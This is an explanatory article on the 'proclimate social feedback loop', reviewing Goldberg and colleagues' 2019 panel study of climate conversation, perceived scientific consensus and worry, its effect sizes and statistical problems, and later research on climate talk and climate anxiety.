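# The proclimate social feedback loop: does talking about climate change raise concern, and would talk about AI catastrophe do the same?

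## What is the proclimate social feedback loop?

The proclimate social feedback loop is a hypothesis about how conversation sustains public concern over climate change. It holds that people who talk about global warming with family and friends come to believe that more climate scientists agree about it, and that this belief leads them to talk about it more. The name dates from *Discussing global warming leads to greater acceptance of climate science* (Goldberg, van der Linden and colleagues, July 2019), which reported on 1,263 American adults, 905 of whom answered the same questions again about seven months later. "Proclimate" means that the change is towards accepting climate science and worrying about warming. A feedback loop is a process whose result affects its cause, and in this one the result strengthens the cause.

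The proposed loop has three steps. First, a person discusses global warming with people close to her and learns that climate scientists overwhelmingly think humans are causing it. The usual estimate of agreement is 97%, but *Climate change in the American mind* (Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues, 2019) found that only 17% of American adults put the figure above 90%. Second, this knowledge makes her more inclined to accept that warming is real and human-caused, and to worry about it. Third, it makes her more likely to bring the subject up again, which restarts the loop. Goldberg, a social psychologist at Yale, speculated in the Los Angeles Times' *Want to do something about global warming?* that this last step may happen because people find it easier to share a belief they are sure of than their ambivalence.

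Talking about climate change affects what people believe about scientists, and those beliefs in turn affect how much people talk. Acceptance and worry are results of this loop rather than parts of it. Goldberg and colleagues did not test whether a more worried person later talks more.

Several terms in this account have narrow meanings. Discussion, or talk, is how often a person says they discuss global warming with family and friends, from 1 (never) to 4 (often). This measure doesn't record who spoke or what anyone said. Perceived scientific agreement is the person's estimate of the percentage of climate scientists who think human-caused global warming is happening. Acceptance is the person's own belief that warming is happening and that people are the main cause. Worry is their answer to "How worried are you about global warming?", from 1 (not at all) to 4 (very). Someone can accept all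 of the science without worrying. Worry is also different from climate anxiety, which is distress about climate change that sometimes impairs daily life and which psychologists measure with separate scales.

The second step of the claim comes from an older theory, the gateway belief model. In that model, learning how much scientists agree changes a person's own beliefs and worry, which in turn change their support for action. The 2019 study added conversation as one way people might learn about that agreement.

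### What a second round of questions adds

A single survey can show that talk and concern are correlated, but not why. In December 2022, 83% of the Americans whom researchers class as "Alarmed" about global warming discussed it with family and friends, compared with 10% of the "Dismissive" (George Mason University Center for Climate Change Communication, 2023). Worry might have led the Alarmed to talk, talk might have made them worry, or an interest in politics might have produced both.

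A panel study questions the same people more than once, and each round is called a wave. Its main advantage is that it measures change within individuals, which separate samples cannot do (Pew Research Center, 2015). This helps researchers study cause and effect, but some people always drop out between waves, and those who stay may differ from those who leave (Hillygus and Snell, 2017).

The usual tool for two waves is the cross-lagged panel model, which predicts each variable at the second wave from both variables at the first. Leaving out constants and error terms, it amounts to two equations:

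- agreement at wave 2 = *a* × agreement at wave 1 + *b* × talk at wave 1
- talk at wave 2 = *c* × talk at wave 1 + *d* × agreement at wave 1

The coefficients *a* and *c* are autoregressive effects, which measure how persistent each variable is. For example, people who talked a lot in March mostly still talked a lot in October. The coefficients *b* and *d* are cross-lagged effects. A positive *b* means that, among people who gave the same estimate of scientific agreement in March, those who talked more then gave a higher estimate in October. A loop requires both *b* and *d* to be positive. Goldberg and colleagues found that both were, but small, with standardized coefficients of 0.08 and 0.10 (standard deviations of the outcome per standard deviation of the predictor).

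Knowing which answer came first helps, but it does not establish a cause. Stable differences between people, such as a lasting interest in politics, can raise both talk and concern without either causing the other. This could have happened in the 2019 study. Its data come from 2015, when, as Goldberg told the Los Angeles Times, Pope Francis was speaking across the United States about climate change and people were hearing more about it in the media. Someone who followed the news closely might have talked more in the spring and then learned about the scientific consensus from the autumn's coverage, even if her conversations had no effect. An experiment could deal with this problem better. Researchers can't ensure that people have a conversation they are assigned, so the practical option is an encouragement design, in which researchers randomly assign a prompt to talk and compare those who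 received it with those who did not.

### The silence that the loop would break

The hypothesis addressed the puzzle of why many Americans say global warming matters to them but few talk about it, a gap that Goldberg and others call climate silence. In April 2019, Leiserowitz and colleagues found that 64% of adults called the issue at least somewhat important to them personally, while 37% discussed it with family and friends at least occasionally (31% "occasionally", 6% "often"). Only 23% heard people they knew talk about it at least once a month. In November, the figures were 67% for importance and 41% for discussion, according to the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication's *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2019). Goldberg's newspaper interview gives a wider gap, 69% against 37%. The 37% matches the April survey, but 69% in that survey is the share who think global warming is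 happening, not who find it important.

The April figures imply that at least 27% of adults (64 minus 37) find global warming important but keep quiet about it. The number is higher if some of the people who talk about it don't find it important. *Is There a Climate "Spiral of Silence" in America?* (2016), an earlier note from the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication, gives a better measure because it combines the two questions. Among people who called global warming important, 54% rarely or never talked about it with family and friends. The bar for "important" is low, though. About half of the 64% in April 2019 had chosen "somewhat", and most people find many things somewhat important without ever bringing them up in conversation.

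In the proclimate social feedback loop, talking about climate change affects what people believe about others' opinions, and this change in belief leads to more talk. The loop is the reverse of the spiral of silence. AURA Lab's *Spiral of silence* traces that theory to Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann, who first set it out in 1974. In the spiral, people who think they are outnumbered keep quiet, which makes their side look even smaller, so more of them fall silent.

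The match is loose, however, because Noelle-Neumann's theory concerns what people think their fellow citizens believe, while the 2019 study asked what people think climate scientists believe. Americans do misjudge one another on this subject (on average they guessed that 54% of the country thought global warming was happening, when 69% did), and that error could contribute to a spiral of silence, but Goldberg and colleagues did not include it in the loop they tested.

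It is also unclear whether a spiral explains much of the silence. Geiger and Swim's *Climate of silence* (2016) found that people who thought others did not share their view expected to look less competent if they discussed climate change. Correcting this misjudgement made concerned participants more willing to discuss it. But the mixed-methods study *They Talk about the Weather, but No One Does Anything about It* found no evidence of a spiral. Only ten respondents (2%) said they avoided the topic because it was too contentious or political. The two findings could both be right, since people may not recognise fear of embarrassment as their own motive. Still, Goldberg himself acknowledged that the issue isn't salient for some people, and the more the silence is due to indifference, the fewer people there are who want to talk but hold back.

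### Three loops under one name

Writers on climate communication use the phrase "feedback loop" for at least three different processes, and the evidence for each is different.

Goldberg and colleagues tested a loop between how much a person talks about climate change and how much scientific agreement she perceives. Their model compares her talk at the first survey wave with her estimate of agreement at the second, and her estimate at the first with her talk at the second. Talking could raise her estimate because friends told her about the consensus, because she convinced herself by arguing the case, or because she looked up the facts before a conversation. The paper lists "self-persuasion" among its keywords, but asking people how often they discuss a subject doesn't show whether they were speaking or listening. If talking mainly persuades the talker, then asking concerned people to speak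 up will mainly deepen their own concern.

In a second version of the loop, talk and worry each raise the other. The 2019 study covers at most half of this, since it treats worry only as an outcome. Chan, Tam and colleagues (2025) tested something close to the full loop in *The bidirectional relationship between interpersonal climate change discussion and climate change anxiety*. In two-wave studies in the United States and China, they found that climate anxiety predicted later talk and that talk predicted later anxiety, and they described a potential feedback loop. Anxiety is not the same as worry, so this is only a partial test. The results also make the loop look less benign, and Chan and colleagues concluded that researchers need to find out when such conversations help people and when they are "maladaptive".

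In the third version, talk spreads from person to person. Ann talks to Ben, Ben grows more concerned and talks to Carla, and more people end up talking about climate change. To observe this, researchers would have to follow both people in a conversation, or map a network of acquaintances over time. The 2019 panel could not show it because Goldberg and colleagues surveyed a national sample of individuals but not the friends and relatives their respondents talked to.

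Advice to "talk about it" usually depends on this last version of the loop. A loop within one person can turn an occasional talker into a frequent one, but it then reaches a limit, because the scale of talk ends at "often" and perceived agreement among scientists can't exceed 100%. Only spread between people would bring in newcomers. A campaign that urged people to talk about AI catastrophe (very large-scale harm from advanced AI, up to human extinction) would also depend on that spread.

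### How the finding became advice

The shift from the first version to the third begins in the 2019 paper. Its results concern respondents' own answers, but its closing discussion describes people drawing "their friends and family" into the loop. Goldberg and colleagues also suggest that encouraging engaged people to talk with less engaged relatives could be effective. This is reasonable to try, but their data contain no case of it.

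In a Los Angeles Times interview the week the study was published, Goldberg called the effect "modest". A step up in discussion, say from "rarely" to "occasionally", predicted a rise of 2 to 3 percentage points in perceived agreement. Goldberg described this step as "an increase in discussion", and the newspaper wrote that simply talking more often shifted people's perceptions. But the cross-lagged effect compares people who were already at different steps of the scale at the first wave, not people who began to talk more. Goldberg also said that small changes of this kind can lead to "big practical differences", but the study's outcomes were beliefs and worry, and it did not measure votes, purchases or any other action.

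Four years later, the George Mason University Center for Climate Change Communication published a profile of who talks about climate change, using a December 2022 survey of 1,085 adults. Among people who heard others discuss global warming at least once a month, 76% discussed it themselves, compared with 22% of the rest. The centre warned that its correlational data could not determine causes, but inferred that encouraging more people to talk, along with more climate journalism, can help create a "self-reinforcing feedback loop" of supportive social norms and further conversation. In this loop, the perceived attitudes of friends and family take the place that scientific agreement had in the 2019 one. A single survey cannot show that the loop exists, and part of the gap between 76% and 22% is close to automatic, because anyone who discusses a subject with friends will also hear them discuss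 it.

The environmental group ecoAmerica shortened the claim further. In *Americans Feel Most Comfortable Talking About Climate Change With Friends and Family* (2023), it wrote that climate conversations create a loop "resulting in further conversation". It linked to the 2019 paper but left out the middle step, what people believe about scientists. The remaining claim is that people who talk now tend to talk later, which may be no more than habit. In ecoAmerica's own survey of 1,056 adults in January 2023, 67% said they felt comfortable talking about climate change with family, a higher share than for any other group. ecoAmerica took this as a sign that campaigners had succeeded in making climate change a kitchen-table issue. But comfort is a poor guide to how often people discuss the subject. In the George Mason centre's survey a month earlier, 63% of Americans said they rarely or never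 discussed it with family and friends.

By April 2025, the loop was being described as wholly social. In *How To Encourage More People to Talk About Climate Change*, an article for TIME, Kluger (2025) explained "proclimate social feedback loop" as meaning that the more people discuss a topic, the likelier others are to join in. The study that the name comes from did not observe this person-to-person version. Kluger was reporting on a new paper, *Breaking the climate silence* (Orr, Borth and colleagues, 2025), which drew on three surveys from 2020 and 2021 with more than 3,000 respondents in all. He wrote that those surveys had left open whether people's beliefs and feelings led to their conversations or merely existed alongside them, and that the new statistical analysis was done to find out. Because people reported their worries and their conversations in the same sitting, such an analysis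 can show which answers go with frequent talk when the other answers are held constant, but not which came first. The paper's subtitle uses the more careful word "predictors".

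## What did the 2019 panel study measure and find?

Unlike those later surveys, the 2019 study used answers collected from the same people twice. The data first appeared in *The Francis Effect* (2015), a report by the George Mason University Center for Climate Change Communication on whether the Pope had changed Americans' views of global warming. Goldberg and colleagues later used the data to study conversation and published their results as a two-page brief report in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*.

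### The panel and the questions

The 1,263 people in the first wave belonged to KnowledgePanel, a standing group that takes online surveys for the market research firm GfK. Leiserowitz and colleagues explain that GfK recruits members by dialling random telephone numbers and sampling postal addresses, and lends a computer and internet access to anyone who has none. This makes the panel much closer to a cross-section of American adults than a group of volunteers would be. The first wave ran from 27 February to 10 March 2015, and 905 of the participants (72%) returned in the autumn.

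The other 358 are still in the analysis. Goldberg and colleagues handled the missing answers with full information maximum likelihood, which finds the coefficients that make all the recorded answers most probable. A person who answered only in March still adds information about how the March answers are related. The method avoids bias if people's recorded answers account for who dropped out, but it cannot recover how the missing people changed.

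Some answers were also missing, because 32% of the sample gave no estimate of scientific agreement in March. If those people stayed in the panel at the same rate as everyone else, only about 615 of the 905 respondents who took part in both waves gave an estimate in the first, and some of them may not have given one in the second. Goldberg and colleagues report a sample of 1,263, but their evidence on how estimates of agreement changed comes from about half that many people, or fewer.

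The table below lists the five questions, the scales Goldberg and colleagues used, and the first-wave answers, which Leiserowitz and colleagues published at the time.

| Measure | Question | Scale | Answers in March 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talk | "How often do you discuss global warming with your family and friends?" | 1 (never) to 4 (often) | Never 36%, rarely 38%, occasionally 23%, often 3% |
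| Perceived scientific agreement | "what percentage of climate scientists think that human-caused global warming is happening?" | 0 to 100% | Mean 64%, median 68%, among those who gave a figure |
| Belief that warming is happening | Whether the person thinks warming "is or is not happening" | From 1 for no to 3 for yes, with "don't know" in the middle | No 18%, don't know 19%, yes 63% |
| Belief that people cause it | "Assuming global warming is happening, do you think it is..." | 1 (not happening), 2 (mostly natural), 3 (mostly human) | Not happening 10%, natural 32%, human 52% |
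| Worry | "How worried are you about global warming?" | 1 (not at all) to 4 (very) | Not at all 19%, not very 29%, somewhat 41%, very 11% |

Only 3% of the sample, or about 38 people, said they discussed global warming often. The findings about talk therefore come almost entirely from differences between people who never, rarely and occasionally discuss it, and they provide little evidence about what happens when someone goes from talking about it occasionally to often. The scale for human causation treats its three categories as evenly spaced, so a change from denying that warming is happening to blaming natural causes counts as much as a change from blaming natural causes to blaming human ones.

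### The two equations

Write *T* for talk and *A* for perceived agreement, with 1 for the March wave and 2 for the autumn wave, and measure both in standard deviations from the average. With the published coefficients filled in, the two cross-lagged equations become:

- *A*₂ = *a* × *A*₁ + 0.080 × *T*₁ + error
- *T*₂ = *c* × *T*₁ + 0.100 × *A*₁ + error

As before, *a* and *c* are the autoregressive effects, and the two numbers are the cross-lagged effects. The 95% confidence interval was 0.029 to 0.131 for the effect of talk on later perceived agreement, and 0.042 to 0.156 for the effect of perceived agreement on later talk. Goldberg and colleagues calculated these intervals by bootstrapping, which means drawing 1,000 new samples at random from their respondents, with repeats allowed, and re-estimating the model on each one.

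Neither interval includes zero, so chance alone is unlikely to explain either result. The intervals overlap almost completely, so the data give no reason to think one direction is stronger than the other. Both intervals are wide, and the true figure for talk could plausibly be a third of the estimate or more than one and a half times the estimate.

Goldberg and colleagues write that talk "led to increased perceptions" of agreement, which suggests both that talk had a causal effect and that people's estimates rose. The coefficient doesn't quite measure a rise, because it compares people with one another. If every respondent's estimate had gone up by ten points regardless of how much they talked, the cross-lagged effect would have been zero. If everyone's estimate had fallen, but the talkers' had fallen less, it would have been positive. The average did rise in this panel, from 64.7% to 67.4%,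 according to an earlier analysis of the same respondents, *Perceptions of scientific consensus predict later beliefs* (van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach, 2018). The model leaves out that shared rise and tests whether people who talked more ended up higher than their March answers would have predicted.

The equations include no other variables about the respondents. Goldberg and colleagues mention no controls for party, age or news media use, so any of these could account for part of either coefficient.

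### What the coefficients amount to in percentage points

Van der Linden and colleagues report that estimates of scientific agreement had a standard deviation of about 23 percentage points in both waves. Multiplying 23.4 by 0.080 gives 1.9, so among people who gave the same estimate in March, those who talked one standard deviation more about climate change gave an estimate about 1.9 points higher in the autumn.

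The March answers in the table imply that a standard deviation of talk is about 0.84 steps on the four-point scale. A full step, such as from "never" to "rarely", therefore corresponds to a difference of about 2.2 points, with a confidence interval of 0.8 to 3.6. The estimate is consistent with the 2 to 3 points that Goldberg gave the Los Angeles Times.

Suppose two people both said in March that 60% of climate scientists agree, and one never discusses the subject while the other does so occasionally. The model predicts that their autumn estimates will differ by 4 or 5 points. For comparison, the average respondent's estimate was about 32 points below the usual figure of 97%. The whole panel's average rose by 2.7 points over the same seven months, more than the model predicts for a one-step difference in how often people discuss the subject.

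Goldberg argued in the interview that a modest shift matters a lot when people's estimates are near 50%, which he called the most common estimate. This seems doubtful if everyone shifts by the same small amount, because a person who moves from 50% to 52% still thinks that scientists are about evenly split. But the average would also rise by a little over 2 points if one person in twenty learned the real figure and moved from 50% to 97%, while the other nineteen learned nothing. That would be a better result for anyone who hopes that conversation informs people. The published coefficients are consistent with either pattern.

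In the other direction, from estimates of scientific agreement to talk, the coefficient of 0.100 means that a person whose March estimate was 23 points higher reported about 0.09 of a step more talk in the autumn. That is equivalent to about nine in a hundred such people being one step higher on the scale. Someone who thought 97% of climate scientists agree, rather than half, would be expected to report less than a fifth of a step more talk.

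These effects look larger when compared with other psychological research. *Effect Size Guidelines for Cross-Lagged Effects* (Orth, Meier and colleagues, 2022) collected 1,028 coefficients from models of this type in twelve psychology journals. A quarter were at or below about 0.03, half at or below 0.07, and three quarters at or below 0.12. Orth and colleagues propose calling those values small, medium and large. By that standard, 0.080 is a medium effect, near the 55th percentile, and 0.100 is medium to large, near the 65th.

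The benchmarks are low because a person's earlier answer already predicts much of the later one, so another variable can explain only what has changed in between. A coefficient of 0.1 would be unimpressive as an ordinary correlation but can be respectable here. Still, the benchmarks only rank a coefficient among other published coefficients, many of which may have the same problems of interpretation. For a campaigner deciding whether a gain of 2 percentage points is worthwhile, the percentage points themselves are a better guide than the benchmarks.

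### From agreement to acceptance and worry

The rest of the model concerns what people themselves believe and feel. For each of the three outcomes (believing that warming is happening, believing that people cause it, and worrying about it) there is a further equation. With *Y* for the outcome, it is roughly:

- *Y*₂ = *p* × *A*₂ + *q* × *T*₂ + *r* × *Y*₁ + error

Goldberg and colleagues found that people whose estimates of scientific agreement had risen more than expected were also more likely to accept that warming is happening and human-caused, and to worry about it. Once the model took these estimates into account, people who had come to talk about climate change more than expected were still more worried, but no more accepting of the science. Talk was therefore linked to acceptance only through people's estimates of scientific agreement.

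Researchers measure such a link by multiplying the coefficients along the route, and the product is called an indirect effect. For example, the indirect effect of March talk on autumn worry through perceived agreement is 0.080 times *p*. Goldberg and colleagues report this effect as 0.018, so *p* is about 0.23.

All six indirect effects were very small. Talk had indirect effects, through perceived agreement, of 0.015 on believing that warming is happening, 0.025 on believing that people cause it, and 0.018 on worry. Perceived agreement had indirect effects, through talk, of 0.004, 0.003 and 0.007 on the same outcomes. If the whole chain is causal, a one-step increase in talk would raise worry by about a fiftieth of a step through perceived agreement. It would also move about 14 people in every 1,000 up one category in the belief that warming is happening, say from "don't know" to "yes".

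The evidence for the second link in this chain is also weaker than the evidence for the first. Talk was measured in March, before perceived agreement, but perceived agreement and worry were both measured in the same autumn questionnaire. In the model, perceived agreement affects worry, but the data would look much the same if people had grown more worried first and then raised their estimates of agreement.

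An earlier analysis of the same panel by van der Linden and colleagues found that perceived agreement and belief in human-caused warming each predicted the other. Perceived agreement in March predicted belief in the autumn (coefficient 0.24), and belief in March predicted perceived agreement in the autumn (0.16). Some of what the 2019 model counts as agreement changing beliefs may therefore be beliefs changing estimates of agreement. Van der Linden and colleagues also noted that answers given in the same wave were more closely related (correlations of 0.37 and 0.41) than answers given months apart. They suggested that a "common method factor" might be responsible, meaning that something about how people fill in a questionnaire may push several of their answers in the same direction. If so, the indirect effect in the 2019 model will partly reflect this, because its second half is estimated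 from answers given in a single wave.

With a third wave, researchers could have measured each proposed cause before its effect. They could then have tested whether talk in the first wave predicted perceived agreement in the second, and whether perceived agreement in the second predicted worry in the third.

The model also uses March worry to help predict autumn worry, but not autumn talk, so the study could not test whether worried people go on to talk more, even though both questionnaires covered worry and talk. The omission could also affect the results for the loop that Goldberg and colleagues did test. People who think scientists agree also tend to be more worried, and if worry makes people talk, some of the 0.100 attributed to perceived agreement is due to worry instead.

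### Indirect effects that look too precise

Goldberg and colleagues report that the indirect effects of talk are significantly stronger than those of perceived agreement, with *Z* values of 13.9 for believing that warming is happening, 8.8 for believing that people cause it, and 3.0 for worry. (*Z* is the difference between two estimates divided by its standard error, and researchers usually treat anything above 1.96 as significant.) The team concludes that encouraging people to talk "may be a productive way to initiate the social feedback loop".

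A *Z* of 13.9 is surprising in a study of this size, and the published intervals do not appear to support it. The indirect effect of talk on believing that warming is happening is a product whose first factor is 0.080. The paper's interval for that factor runs from 0.029 to 0.131, a more than fourfold range. The product must be at least as uncertain in relative terms unless errors in the two factors cancel, which is unlikely in a model like this one. Yet the published interval for the product runs only from 0.013 to 0.016.

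The table below compares each published interval with the narrowest one the first factor would allow if the second were known exactly. The last column is a rough recalculation from the published coefficients and does not come from Goldberg and colleagues.

| Route | Indirect effect | Published 95% interval | Narrowest plausible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talk → agreement → happening | 0.015 | 0.013 to 0.016 | 0.005 to 0.025 |
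| Talk → agreement → human-caused | 0.025 | 0.021 to 0.030 | 0.009 to 0.041 |
| Talk → agreement → worry | 0.018 | 0.013 to 0.023 | 0.007 to 0.029 |
| Agreement → talk → happening | 0.004 | 0.003 to 0.004 | 0.002 to 0.006 |
| Agreement → talk → human-caused | 0.003 | 0.002 to 0.004 | 0.001 to 0.005 |
| Agreement → talk → worry | 0.007 | 0.001 to 0.012 | 0.003 to 0.011 |

The first five of the six published intervals are too narrow, and the *Z* values are too high for the same reason. The published intervals imply *Z* values of about 13.6 for believing that warming is happening, 9.4 for believing that people cause it, and 2.9 for worry, which are close to the ones in the paper. With standard errors that reflect the uncertainty in the first factor, these fall to about 2.2, 2.7 and 1.8. They are still too high, because they ignore the uncertainty in the second factor. By this calculation, the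 difference is reasonably clear for believing that people cause warming, borderline for believing that it is happening, and not significant for worry.

Goldberg and colleagues also report two results that seem to conflict. The first is that rising talk did not directly lead to greater acceptance, which means that *q* was not significant for either belief. The second is that perceived agreement had significant indirect effects on both beliefs through talk. Those effects are products with *q* as a factor, so if researchers can't distinguish *q* from zero, they should not normally be able to distinguish the products from zero either.

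The journal does not appear to have issued a correction, and Goldberg and colleagues explain only that their intervals come from the 1,000 bootstrap samples. An error in calculating or reporting the six intervals seems more likely than estimates this precise. Such an error would not affect the two cross-lagged effects, whose intervals are about as wide as expected. The finding that talk is linked to acceptance through perceived agreement would probably also hold, but with a wider margin of error.

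Even if the *Z* values were right, the comparison would be a poor reason to prefer promoting conversation to telling people about the consensus. Talk has the larger indirect effect because it works through perceived agreement, which is strongly related to people's beliefs and worry, whereas perceived agreement works through talk, which is only weakly related to them. The comparison also leaves out the most obvious possibility, that knowing about the consensus could change someone's mind directly, without any conversation. The coefficient of 0.24 that van der Linden and colleagues found between perceived agreement and later belief includes that direct route. It is almost ten times the largest indirect effect of talk, although they measured belief on a slightly different scale.

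## Do worry and talk feed each other?

Most people probably take "proclimate social feedback loop" to mean that talking about climate change makes people worry, and worried people talk about it more. Goldberg and colleagues did not test that loop, and the closest test so far used climate anxiety in place of worry.

Chan and colleagues found in two-wave studies in the United States and China that talk and climate anxiety each predicted the other. They had reason to suspect an effect in each direction. Conversation exposes people to more information about climate change and keeps their minds on it, which could make them anxious. Anxiety can also be a healthy response to a threat and move people to act, and bringing up the subject with a friend is one of the easier ways to do that.

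The Chinese half of the study is useful because party loyalty strongly affects how Americans feel about climate change and might explain the American result. The split between Republicans and Democrats can't explain the same pattern in China, though other lasting differences between people could.

### What "climate anxiety" covers

How worrying this loop would be depends on what the anxious people were feeling, which could have ranged from unease to distress that kept them awake. Psychologists measure climate anxiety in two main ways, and Chan, Lin and colleagues used both on the same people in *From negative feelings to impairments*.

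For the first measure, people rate how strongly they feel fear, worry, anxiety and tension when they think about climate change, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very strongly). For the second, they rate how often climate change disrupts their lives on 13 items, from 1 (never) to 5 (almost always). Eight items cover cognitive-emotional impairment, which includes trouble concentrating, nightmares and crying. The other five cover functional impairment, such as failing to get work done or being less able to have fun with family and friends.

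Worry is one of the four feelings in the first measure, so a loop between talk and those feelings would be almost the same as a loop between talk and worry. A loop between talk and impairment, however, would be a public health problem. The feelings are much more common than impairment. Among more than 900 American adults who took the first survey in 2022, the average score was 2.71 for anxious feelings, 1.47 for cognitive-emotional impairment and 1.38 for functional impairment. An earlier study by some of the same researchers found groups of people with strong feelings about climate change and little impairment, but no group that had impairment without the feelings.

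### How much worry changes

A panel with three or more waves could track talk and worry more closely, but no one appears to have published one. The nearest is a German panel that measured worry and anxiety but not talk. *Climate change knowledge is associated with greater worry but less anxiety* reports on 1,152 adults whom researchers surveyed four times, three months apart. Changes within people over that period accounted for only 13% of the variance in climate worry, and lasting differences between people accounted for the other 87%. For climate anxiety, changes within people accounted for 23%.

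This leaves little room for a feedback loop over a period of months. If conversation raises worry, the effect must fall within that 13%, which also includes the effects of news, weather and people's moods when they fill in a questionnaire. Years of conversation may still have helped to create the lasting differences. Someone whose family discussed climate change at dinner might already be a steady worrier before a study begins. But in a panel lasting less than a year, her worry would look like a fixed trait, and a campaign to produce the same effect would take a long time.

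### What goes with talking

Research on worry itself mostly relies on surveys that question each person once. One of the most thorough survey analyses, by Orr and colleagues, tested which beliefs, feelings and experiences go with frequent talk about global warming among 3,079 American adults. According to the journal's press release, published in Scimex's *Media coverage prompts more conversations about climate change* (2025), four factors did: worry, perceived risk, exposure to media coverage and perceived social norms.

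Social norms were the strongest predictor of talking about global warming. They include what people think their family and friends do about the problem (descriptive norms) and expect of them (injunctive norms). So worry is at most one of several things that lead people to talk, and it may matter less than whether they expect listeners to be receptive.

Accounts of the study differ on whether perceived scientific agreement predicts talking about climate change. The 2019 loop works only if perceived agreement makes people talk. The abstract lists "perceived scientific consensus" among the significant predictors. Orr also told The Revelator, an environmental news site, that the study had helped her focus on topics "correlated to more climate conversations", and she named the scientific consensus first. But it is not among the four factors in the press release. And when Kluger interviewed her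 for TIME, Orr offered a reason why perceived agreement, certainty that warming is happening and belief that humans cause it had not been significant predictors. She suggested that these beliefs might make people worry, and that the worry might then make them talk.

The most likely explanation is that perceived agreement is correlated with talk overall, but less so, or not at all, among people who are equally worried. This would fit Orr's explanation to TIME and her remark about correlation, though it fits the abstract less well. Alternatively, the three surveys may have given different results. Either way, perceived agreement was a weaker predictor of talk than social norms were.

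If Orr's explanation is right, Goldberg and colleagues may have found a link between perceived agreement and later talk because perceiving agreement worries people, and worried people talk more. In that case, telling people about the consensus would get them talking only if it also worried them.

### The same data with the arrow reversed

Orr and colleagues wrote that people with more worry, media exposure and perceived risk are "in turn more likely to talk about climate change with others". Other researchers have used the same kind of data but assumed that talk leads to worry. *Climate change discussion with family and friends and media exposure's influence* (2024) surveyed 320 students at a university in Hong Kong and treated talk as a cause of worry, and worry as a cause of support for policies to cut carbon emissions. Stevenson, Peterson and Bondell (2016), in *The influence of personal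 beliefs, friends, and family in building climate change concern among adolescents*, likewise treated conversations with friends and family as building concern among 426 American middle-school students.

A single survey can't show whether worry leads to talk or talk leads to worry, so researchers have to assume a direction before they run the analysis. Suppose talk and worry have a correlation of 0.5, and both are measured in standard deviations. A regression that uses worry to predict talk has a coefficient of 0.5 and explains a quarter of the variance, and so does one that uses talk to predict worry. Adding other variables, such as age or party, doesn't help. In an ordinary linear regression with the same controls, the test of whether worry predicts talk has exactly the same p-value as the test of whether talk predicts worry.

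The same problem applies to social norms. People who believe their friends care about global warming may talk about it more because they expect agreement. Talking with their friends may also have led them to that belief.

Surveys repeated every year with new people are slightly more informative than a single survey. Swim et al. (2021) used surveys of 22,468 Americans between 2010 and 2019 and found that worry rose faster in the two youngest generations than in older ones, as did anger and guilt to a lesser degree. These shifts in emotion helped explain why talk also increased more among the young, though the differences between generations were small. Because worry and talk both changed over the decade, the findings rule out the possibility that worriers have just always been talkative people. But they don't show that the worry came first. Young people may have worried more because their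 friends had started talking about climate change, or news coverage may have increased both.

### Eight days of conversations

Daily diaries can show what happens around a particular conversation, which surveys months or years apart can't. In *Talking Climate*, a master's thesis in psychology, Tupone (2026) followed 121 people for eight days. Each day they reported their feelings about climate change and what they had done for the environment. When they had talked about climate change, they also reported how anxious or optimistic the other people had seemed.

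On days when people talked about climate change, they felt more anxious and took more private action, such as saving energy at home. They did not feel more optimistic or take more public action, such as joining a protest or writing to a politician. Tupone also found that anxiety accounted for the link between conversation and private action. This would be expected if talking makes people anxious and anxiety makes them act.

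However, the order of events within a day is still uncertain. Someone who wakes up anxious after reading about a flood might mention it to her husband and then decide to cycle to work, and her diary would look the same as if the conversation had caused both the worry and the decision to cycle. Answering questions about climate change every evening might also have made people think and talk about it more than usual.

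Tupone found no significant link between how anxious other people had seemed and how anxious the participants felt, though we would expect one if people caught anxiety from one another. Perhaps the subject of a conversation matters more than the mood of the person who raises it, or perhaps people are bad at judging how anxious their friends are. With 121 participants, Tupone could also have missed a modest effect. The same caution applies to the findings on public action, because few people go to a protest or write to a politician in any given week.

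### Is more worry a gain?

If talk does make people worry more, that may or may not be good. One argument in favor of worry is that it leads to action. *Scoping review*, an overview of research on climate anxiety and worry in children, adolescents and young adults, supports this argument, describing both as often motivating action and not necessarily harmful. But much of the evidence is correlational, and people who already care about the environment probably worry more and do more.

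Chan and colleagues' finding that anxiety predicted later talk is the best longitudinal evidence that anxiety motivates people, if talk counts as action. For other kinds of action, the most careful study found no such effect. McLean (2024), in *Do Climate Anxiety and Pro-Environmental Behaviour Affect One Another?*, surveyed 700 adults in Australia and New Zealand every month for five months. She tested whether people who were more anxious than usual one month tended to do more for the environment than usual the next. Her model removes lasting differences between people by giving each person their own baseline, which a two-wave study can't do.

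McLean found no sign that anxiety led to action or that action relieved anxiety, although mental health specialists often recommend action for that purpose. However, she measured anxiety with the impairment scale, and almost everyone scored very low on it. Few people have nightmares about climate change, so it is hard to detect what those nightmares lead to. Ordinary worry could still motivate people, and her study would miss it.

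The case against welcoming more worry is that worry makes people's lives worse. In the largest study of this question, Mcbride, Hammond and colleagues (2021) examined two annual waves of a national panel in New Zealand, covering 13,453 people. Those who were more concerned about climate change had slightly more psychological distress a year later than their earlier distress would have predicted. The researchers had expected more harm among younger adults but found no evidence of this. Concern did not predict any change in life satisfaction.

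There is also some evidence that anxious feelings about climate change can develop into impairment. In their first American panel, Chan, Lin and colleagues found that people with stronger feelings of climate anxiety had more cognitive-emotional impairment four months later (standardized coefficient 0.11). People with more cognitive-emotional impairment had more functional impairment four months later (0.25). The analysis allowed for age, gender, education, income and political orientation. Effects in the opposite direction were not significant, which is consistent with the feelings coming first.

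These effects are small for the average person. On the original scales, a full point more in anxious feelings predicted 0.06 of a point more in cognitive-emotional impairment, and a full point more in that predicted 0.24 of a point more in functional impairment. If the effects are causal and work in that order, multiplying them puts someone at the top of the five-point scale for feelings only about 0.06 of a point higher in functional impairment than someone at the bottom. Still, a conversation that doesn't affect most people's sleep might be bad for a few who already tend to dwell on things.

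In a second panel, of 683 American parents, Chan, Lin and colleagues found that general anxiety and anxious feelings about climate change each predicted the other six months later. So some of the distress that seems to come from climate change may be felt by people who are anxious about many things, and the people most likely to respond to a frightening conversation may be the ones it would harm most.

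The evidence that worry does a little harm seems somewhat stronger than the evidence that it leads people to do anything beyond talking. A campaign therefore shouldn't count extra worry as a success in itself. It would need to check whether people went on to do something useful. Tupone's diaries give little reason to expect public action, the kind most likely to change policy.

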